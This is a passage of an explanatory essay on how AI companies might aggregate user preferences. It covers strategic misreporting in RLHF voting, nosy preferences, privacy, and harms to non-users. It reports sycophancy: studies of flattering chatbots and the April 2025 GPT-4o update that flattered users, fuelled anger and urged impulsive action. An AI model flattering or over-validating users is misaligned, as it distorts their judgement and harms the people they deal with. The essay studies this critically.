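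Most replies have only one reader, so there is nothing to auction. Payments make more sense for decisions that affect many people for a long time, such as which model to retire, and for organisations that have the resources to work out their reports. Sun and colleagues consider departments of one company, or hospitals in one city, that share the cost of training a model. These groups can pay from a budget, and the AI company knows who they are. *Users as Annotators* (2025), by contrast, points out that ordinary users are often anonymous, so the AI company can't use contracts, performance tests or questions with known answers to check their reports.

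In *Inference Auctions* (2026), a model's users are the bidders, and VCG payments make truthful bidding their best strategy under quasi-linear utility. But they bid on how the provider schedules their requests, not on what the answers say. Serving one user faster delays others by a measurable amount, so it is easier to price than a disagreement about content.

### Why votes don't remove the problem

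To discourage exaggeration, a company that can't charge its users might ask them only which response they prefer. The review *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that annotators can still gain by misreporting when training follows the Borda count.

Ana ranks the models A, C, B. If everyone reports honestly, B, her least favourite, wins under the Borda rule. If she falsely says that she prefers C to A, C wins all its comparisons with A and a third of those with B, which raises its Borda score from 1/2 to 2/3, level with B's. If the company breaks the tie with a coin toss, Ana has an even chance of getting C, which is worth $15 to her, instead of B, which is worth nothing to her.

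Some voting rules are harder to manipulate than others, but the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem limits how much a company can prevent manipulation by choosing a better rule. If a rule doesn't use chance, has at least three possible winners and never gives any voter a reason to lie, then the same voter always decides the result.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines what this means for training. In its example, one of two labellers cares only about detail and the other only about warmth.

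| Response | Detail | Warmth | Honest total | Total after the first labeller lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| b | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

If both labellers are honest, the company chooses a. The first labeller can get the company to choose b by pretending to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail. Her value then rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the other labeller's falls from 1/2 to zero. With one existing method, a single strategic labeller can reduce average utility almost to zero in the worst case, no matter how many others are honest.

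Preventing all such lies can also lower average utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any training method that always makes honesty the best policy achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility, where k is the number of labellers. A method that lets one labeller decide does badly when all the others want the opposite, and a method limited to two fixed options does badly when both are worthless to everyone. Real preferences are usually less opposed than this, and random dictatorship, which is also truthful, lost much less in the four datasets described earlier.

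### Taking the median

The researchers' own method avoids payments by using medians. Suppose three people want a chatbot's answers to be 100, 200 and 600 words long. If the company uses the average, the third person can claim to want 1,500 words and get 600. If it uses the median, the answer stays at 200 words no matter how large a number the third person names. Naming a number below 200 would move the median further from the 600 they want.

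The method applies this idea to each feature of a response in four steps.

1. Estimate how much each labeller values each feature from that person's choices.
2. Work out the range of values that would be consistent with those choices.
3. Take the median across labellers for each feature, for every combination of values within the ranges.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

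In the detail and warmth example, suppose a third labeller also cares only about warmth. The labellers' weights on warmth are then 0, 1 and 1, so the median is 1. If the first labeller claims −1 instead of 0, the median is still 1.

Honesty is only approximately the best policy, because errors in the estimates can change which labeller is the median. The most that someone can gain by lying is of order

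κ·√(d/n),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons that each labeller makes, and κ is larger when those comparisons reveal less about some features. Halving the possible gain therefore takes about four times as many comparisons. The result leaves out a constant, so it doesn't tell a company how many comparisons would be enough.

The loss of average utility has two parts. One is of order √(d/k) and shrinks as the company adds labellers, while the other is of order k·√(d/n) and grows. If the company doubles the number of labellers, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing, so the total number of comparisons rises eightfold.

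The first part shrinks only if the median approaches the average in a large group. In the earlier 60/40 case, the median preference is 2 units in favour of X, but the average is 1.2 units in favour of Y. Adding more users in the same proportions doesn't close the gap. The method resists exaggeration by ignoring how far people are from the median, so it also ignores strong preferences that are real.

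The guarantees also require that the company can adjust each feature independently, for example by making answers warmer without making them less detailed. The method then amounts to a separate majority decision on each feature. Independent adjustment is unrealistic when features conflict, as thoroughness and brevity do.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that standard RLHF can be truthful in a narrower case, when labellers choose without error. Labellers can then change which output they choose but not how strong their preference appears, and the trained model approaches a truthful rule that decides issue by issue. This result, like their equivalence with random dictatorship, doesn't hold when the company keeps only the highest-scoring model, which is why Ana's lie about C worked.

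### Repeated reports and systems in use

Chatbot companies collect feedback continuously, which gives people more opportunities to report strategically. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) notes that most payment schemes cover only a single round, but a worker may accept a loss in one round to gain influence in later ones.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes peer prediction as an older approach to the same problem. Peer prediction pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's, and it can reward honest opinions when there is no correct answer to check them against. This may be enough to stop a hired labeller from clicking at random, but a bonus of a few cents won't stop Ben from lying to get a model worth $8 more to him.

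Community Notes, which decides which notes to show on social media posts, reduces the influence of one-sided voting without paying anyone. According to *Aggregation*, it models each rating as the sum of the rater's general generosity, the note's quality, the match between the rater's and the note's political viewpoints, and random noise. The system shows a note only if its estimated quality is high enough. A hundred enthusiastic ratings from one political side mostly raise the estimate of how partisan the note is, so one side gains little by exaggerating. But someone who first builds a record of rating like the other side could make a partisan note appear to have broad support.

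## Deciding which preferences should count

Even if all three invented users report honestly and the company has found a defensible unit for adding up their gains, the total can still give weight to preferences that should not affect the decision, and it can omit people the decision harms.

### Preferences about other people's answers

Ana may care about the answers Ben gets as well as her own. If the company chooses answers by adding up what people would pay, such "nosy" preferences can easily outweigh those of the person who gets the answer. Suppose Ben would pay $8 for crude political satire that he reads alone, and a million other users would each pay a tenth of a cent to stop him. Together they would pay $1,000, so the company would deny him the satire, even though none of them would ever have seen it.

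In 1970, Amartya Sen showed that nosy preferences cause problems even without adding up people's preferences, a result now called the liberal paradox. *Aggregation* explains it using the example of two people, Prude and Lewd, and a controversial book. The same argument works if we replace the book with an explicit story that a chatbot can show to one of them or to neither.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
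|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would dislike reading the story but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it. Suppose the company accepts two modest principles: each person decides whether they themselves read the story, and the company doesn't choose an outcome if both people prefer a different one.

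- Prude prefers that nobody reads the story to reading it, which rules out showing it to Prude.
- Lewd prefers reading it to nobody reading it, which rules out showing it to nobody.
- Both prefer that Prude reads it to Lewd reading it, which rules out showing it to Lewd.

Together, the principles rule out every outcome. If Prude and Lewd each cared only about their own reading, the company could show the story to Lewd and neither would object. Personal content settings produce that outcome anyway, which violates the second principle because both users would rather Prude read the story. But they share that preference only because each has views about what the other reads. Giving up the second principle seems a small sacrifice for letting people choose their own reading.

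Some preferences about other people's answers should still count. Suppose Caro's former partner asks a chatbot for her new address. Like Prude, Caro objects to an answer that someone else receives, but this answer puts her in danger. One way to separate the two cases is to ask whether the objector would still lose something if they never found out. Prude loses nothing if Lewd reads the story in secret, but Caro is in danger whether or not she knows about the request.

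For such disclosures, *Aggregation* describes the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. The theory holds that whether a flow of information is acceptable depends on who sends it, whom it concerns, who receives it, what kind of information it is and what rules govern its further use. A clinic's chatbot may pass a diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. On this view, a disclosure can violate privacy even if the person it concerns consented to it.

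Willingness to pay is a poor way to settle Caro's case. If she could raise $200 to keep her address private and her former partner would pay $500 for it, this method would favour telling him.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most annotators don't notice antisemitic tropes or sexually demeaning images, a model trained on their judgements will almost certainly cause harm. Such material can harm people who never see it, if it makes others treat them worse. The company then needs evidence of how the material affects readers' behaviour, which a count of objections doesn't provide.

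### People who never use the chatbot

Caro would be in the same danger if she had never used a chatbot, but then the company would have no figure for her. The totals so far include only users. VCG payments charge people for the losses they impose on others, but only if someone reports those losses.

For the invented users, model A leads model C by $30 to $26. Suppose Ana uses A to write complaints to local shops, and the complaints are so long that answering them costs the shopkeepers $10 more than if she had used C. Switching from C to A then leaves the users $4 better off, but the users and shopkeepers together $6 worse off.

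An experiment on flattery gives a rough idea of how such losses could arise. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had people consider a conflict with someone else and get advice from an AI system that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In letters to the other person, 75% of those whose conduct was criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose conduct was endorsed.

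The next table applies those rates to an invented example in which 1,000 users each write one such letter a month, each user would pay $2 a month more for the flattering model, and an apology is worth $10 to the person who receives it.

| Effect of choosing the flattering model | Monthly value |
|---|---|
| Gain to 1,000 users | +$2,000 |
| Loss to 250 people who get no apology | −$2,500 |
| Net effect | −$500 |

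The flattering model produces a net loss if an apology is worth more than $8, but a company's user survey would capture only the $2,000. The example shows only how the company might set up the calculation, because the researchers' analysis of the letters was exploratory and they did not study how recipients fared.

A company can partly fix this by surveying non-users who are likely to bear the effects. It would again have to choose between asking how much they would pay to avoid a harm and how much they would have to be paid to put up with it. It would also have to exclude mere disapproval, or many people with weak objections could outweigh all the users.

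### Do users want flattery?

The $2,000 figure may overstate what users gain, because it is based on the assumption that what people prefer is good for them. *Aggregation* gives the example of a smart pantry that detects someone always eating Doritos and infers that they want more, when they eat them from habit and would prefer healthier food. The best-studied example in AI is **sycophancy**, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its users too much.

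Cheng and colleagues found this tendency in all kinds of requests for advice. On average, 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be wrong, then read one reply. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives.

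| Flattering compared with critical AI | Imagined disputes | Own conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being in the right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

Participants rated the flattering replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted the flattering AI more. But the experiments compared endorsement only with disapproval, because people tended to read "neutral" replies as endorsement. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves, and the experiments can't show whether someone would have been better off without the chatbot.

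*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared flattering, neutral and challenging versions of an AI. In one study, 500 people talked briefly to all three without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. In another, 1,364 people were split between the three versions and a group with no AI. After three weeks, users of the flattering version spent no less time with other people, but they rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one, a small difference over a short period.

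The evidence is mixed. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants made decisions about topics such as investing, charitable giving and public policy. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The standard chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Even so, talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and made answers to factual tasks slightly more accurate. Of 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

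An even more flattering version weakened this effect, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. Weaker evidence suggested that they were also less keen to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots may already flatter people about as much as they like. The tasks may matter too, since people have less reason to seek reassurance about a portfolio decision than about a quarrel with a friend. A company therefore can't assume that users always reward more flattery, or that a flattering chatbot always gives harmful advice.

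### Would users endorse the preference?

The fact that a preference is harmful doesn't show that people would give it up if they thought about it. Someone may know that flattery is bad for their judgement and still want it, just as people drink wine knowing it is bad for them.

People's beliefs about the flattering AI are better evidence. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) observes that truthfulness is among the traits people mention most often when they say what they want from AI. Yet participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments frequently called the flattering model "objective", "fair" or "honest". These participants liked it partly because they misjudged it, so they might well change their minds if they knew how it worked.

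In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants who chose flattery were more likely to explain their choice by saying that the AI understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People can want an easy conversation with something that seems to understand them without being mistaken about the quality of its advice, and many would stand by that preference.

Ratings given after a conversation are also mixed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users gave them. Users rated these conversations more favourably than average. But ratings were well below average where a conversation had actually distorted value judgements or actions, which suggests regret. They were above average where it had distorted beliefs about reality, perhaps because people don't know that their new beliefs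 are false. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker reply.

A company that waits for regret will therefore miss some of the most serious cases. It could instead tell users how a flattering and a frank model differ, let them try both, and ask some weeks later which they would choose for their next serious problem. Their answers wouldn't reveal what a perfectly reflective person would want, but they would at least be the users' own judgements.

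### The update of April 2025

OpenAI had to make such a judgement quickly in April 2025. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. As well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

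Before the launch, the update did well on the standard tests and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI favoured the users' reaction and finished releasing the update on 25 April. Two days later it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on 28 April it began to restore the previous version. It later called the launch "the wrong call". In its first statement, quoted in Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on "short-term feedback".

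The episode is good evidence that approval in a brief test can mislead a developer. It is weaker evidence that users would have rejected the update on reflection, because OpenAI published no data on how many changed their minds. The company monitored feedback after the launch, but its account is based largely on its own view of how a chatbot should behave.

Some people value the behaviour that OpenAI removed. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed posts by ChatGPT users and found that some used its validation as a form of therapy, including one who said her mental health had improved. Others lost confidence in their work when they realised the praise had been flattery. A company that removes validation for everyone helps the second group but takes away support that the first group relied on.

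### When a user can't rank two answers

Users who think carefully may still have no preference to report. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option, yet not consider them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a **preferential gap** and cite experiments that found incomplete preferences of this kind in people.

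Suppose Ben can use a chatbot that forgets his eviction case after each conversation or one that remembers it and gives better advice. He can't decide whether the privacy is worth more than the better advice. He is sure of his choice only when one chatbot is discounted by more than $10. If the two were equally good for him, a $1 discount on either would be enough to make him choose it.

A survey that requires a single price hides this. If Ben types 0, the company will treat the chatbots as equal and think that $1 would sway him. If he types 5, it will record a preference that he doesn't have. It would be more accurate to record a range, with the private chatbot worth between $10 less and $10 more to him than the other.

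The company can add ranges as well as numbers. If the other users favour the chatbot with a memory by $15 in total, including Ben makes its lead between $5 and $25, so his uncertainty doesn't affect the choice. If they favour it by only $4, the total ranges from $6 against it to $14 for it, and the values don't determine which chatbot to choose.

Surveying more people doesn't help. Suppose 10,000 users all have the same gap as Ben, and each types a random figure between −$10 and $10 because the form requires one. The random errors will mostly cancel out, so the average will almost always fall within about 11 cents of zero, and the company will think it has measured the group's preference precisely. But the gaps don't cancel out, so the range for the average user is still −$10 to $10.

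The simplest remedy is to let people answer "I can't compare these" and to offer both versions where possible. When everyone has to share one model, the company must still choose, and it should give its reasons instead of presenting the choice as a measurement.

### Norms instead of totals

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude from problems like these that AI systems should not aim to satisfy people's aggregate preferences. They argue partly that when a developer asks annotators which response is more helpful or less harmful, the annotators apply a standard, so their answers may be weak evidence of what they want for themselves. Even if most users, asked directly, said they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, that wouldn't show that the company should build one.

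They also argue that comparisons between people need a moral justification that utility theory can't supply, and that incomplete preferences make such comparisons harder. Finally, they argue that a single powerful AI system that tried to maximise the satisfaction of all humanity would face an impossible computing task, that no developer would have an incentive to build it impartially, and that it would concentrate enormous power in its creators' hands.

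Their alternative is a form of **contractualism**, the view that rules are justified by fair agreement among the people they affect. Each kind of AI system would follow norms suited to its role. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road. A general assistant would serve its user's interests without harming others, respect the user's deeper values as well as immediate requests, and leave hard choices to the user. AI systems would still use preferences as information about what people value, but would no longer aim to satisfy as many of them as possible.

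This approach handles several of the earlier cases well. An assistant that must not reveal private addresses protects Caro without anyone needing to know what she would pay for that protection. Copyright holders could have a veto over copying, whether or not they use the chatbot. Ben could get a clear account of what each chatbot offers, then decide or put off deciding.

The objections to a single planner for humanity are much weaker against a company choosing between three models, because the company doesn't have to run an economy or infer everyone's preferences about everything. The argument about comparisons still applies to the company, but it is a reason to defend the choice of unit openly, not proof that every unit is indefensible.

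### Agreed norms also trade interests

A defender of totals can reply that choosing a norm also requires weighing one person's interests against another's. A veto for copyright holders deprives readers of some enjoyment, and someone has to judge that the holders' claim is stronger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar comparison in a footnote, where they say that one person's preference to avoid severe illness should outweigh another's preference to avoid the inconvenience of a mask.

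Formal versions of contractualism also need such information. For example, Moore and colleagues treat the Nash product as a contractualist rule, but to apply it, a company must measure each group's utilities and choose a baseline.

Norms can't replace comparisons between people, but some norms need only rough comparisons. For example, we can judge that Caro's safety matters more than her former partner's curiosity without measuring either in dollars. A norm also gives people a public reason, which is easier to dispute than a reward model's score.

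Norms help much less with questions of degree. Nearly everyone can agree that a chatbot should be honest and kind, but people disagree about how bluntly it should tell someone that their novel is dull. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a scale for ranking every outcome. This is plausible, but sometimes people agree on a norm only because it postpones the dispute. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, yet in April 2025 the company's launch process did not test for it. To apply the rule, OpenAI needed a way to tell how much agreement with users was too much.

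Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that if people can't agree, an AI developer could use the norms those people would hypothetically agree to, or give each group its own system when the effects on others are small. Separate systems don't help with a shared decision. To use hypothetical agreement, the developer has to predict what people would accept, and a developer with a financial interest in the answer is a poor judge of that.

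### Who decides which preferences to discount

Filtering preferences raises the same worry. Suppose the company suspects that Ana likes model A partly because it flatters her, and excludes $10 of her $30 as a preference she wouldn't endorse. A's total falls to $20, and C wins with $26. C wins if the company excludes any amount over $4, so whoever estimates how much of Ana's preference is due to flattery effectively chooses the model.

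A company could abuse this power by dismissing inconvenient preferences as unreflective. It might tell users who object to a price rise, or who miss a model that is expensive to run, that they don't know what is good for them. But counting every preference as reported doesn't remove the company's power. OpenAI chose to add thumbs-up ratings to its training and decided how much weight to give them, and both choices affected the responses its users got.

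The case for filtering out a preference is strongest when the company can identify a harm to someone else, such as the disclosure of their address. It is weaker when only the user is at risk. If the company is wrong about such a case, a setting that lets informed adults ask for more reassurance does less damage than a rule that removes the option. However, settings work less well for people whose judgement has already been distorted by flattery.

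For decisions that everyone must share, the company could publish its filtering rules before it sees which model would score best under them. It could also report the totals with and without the filter, as the British Treasury requires for welfare weights. People outside the company, including some users whose preferences were discounted, could review those preferences. For a rule against flattery, the company would hear from both people who say validation helped them and people who were misled by it.
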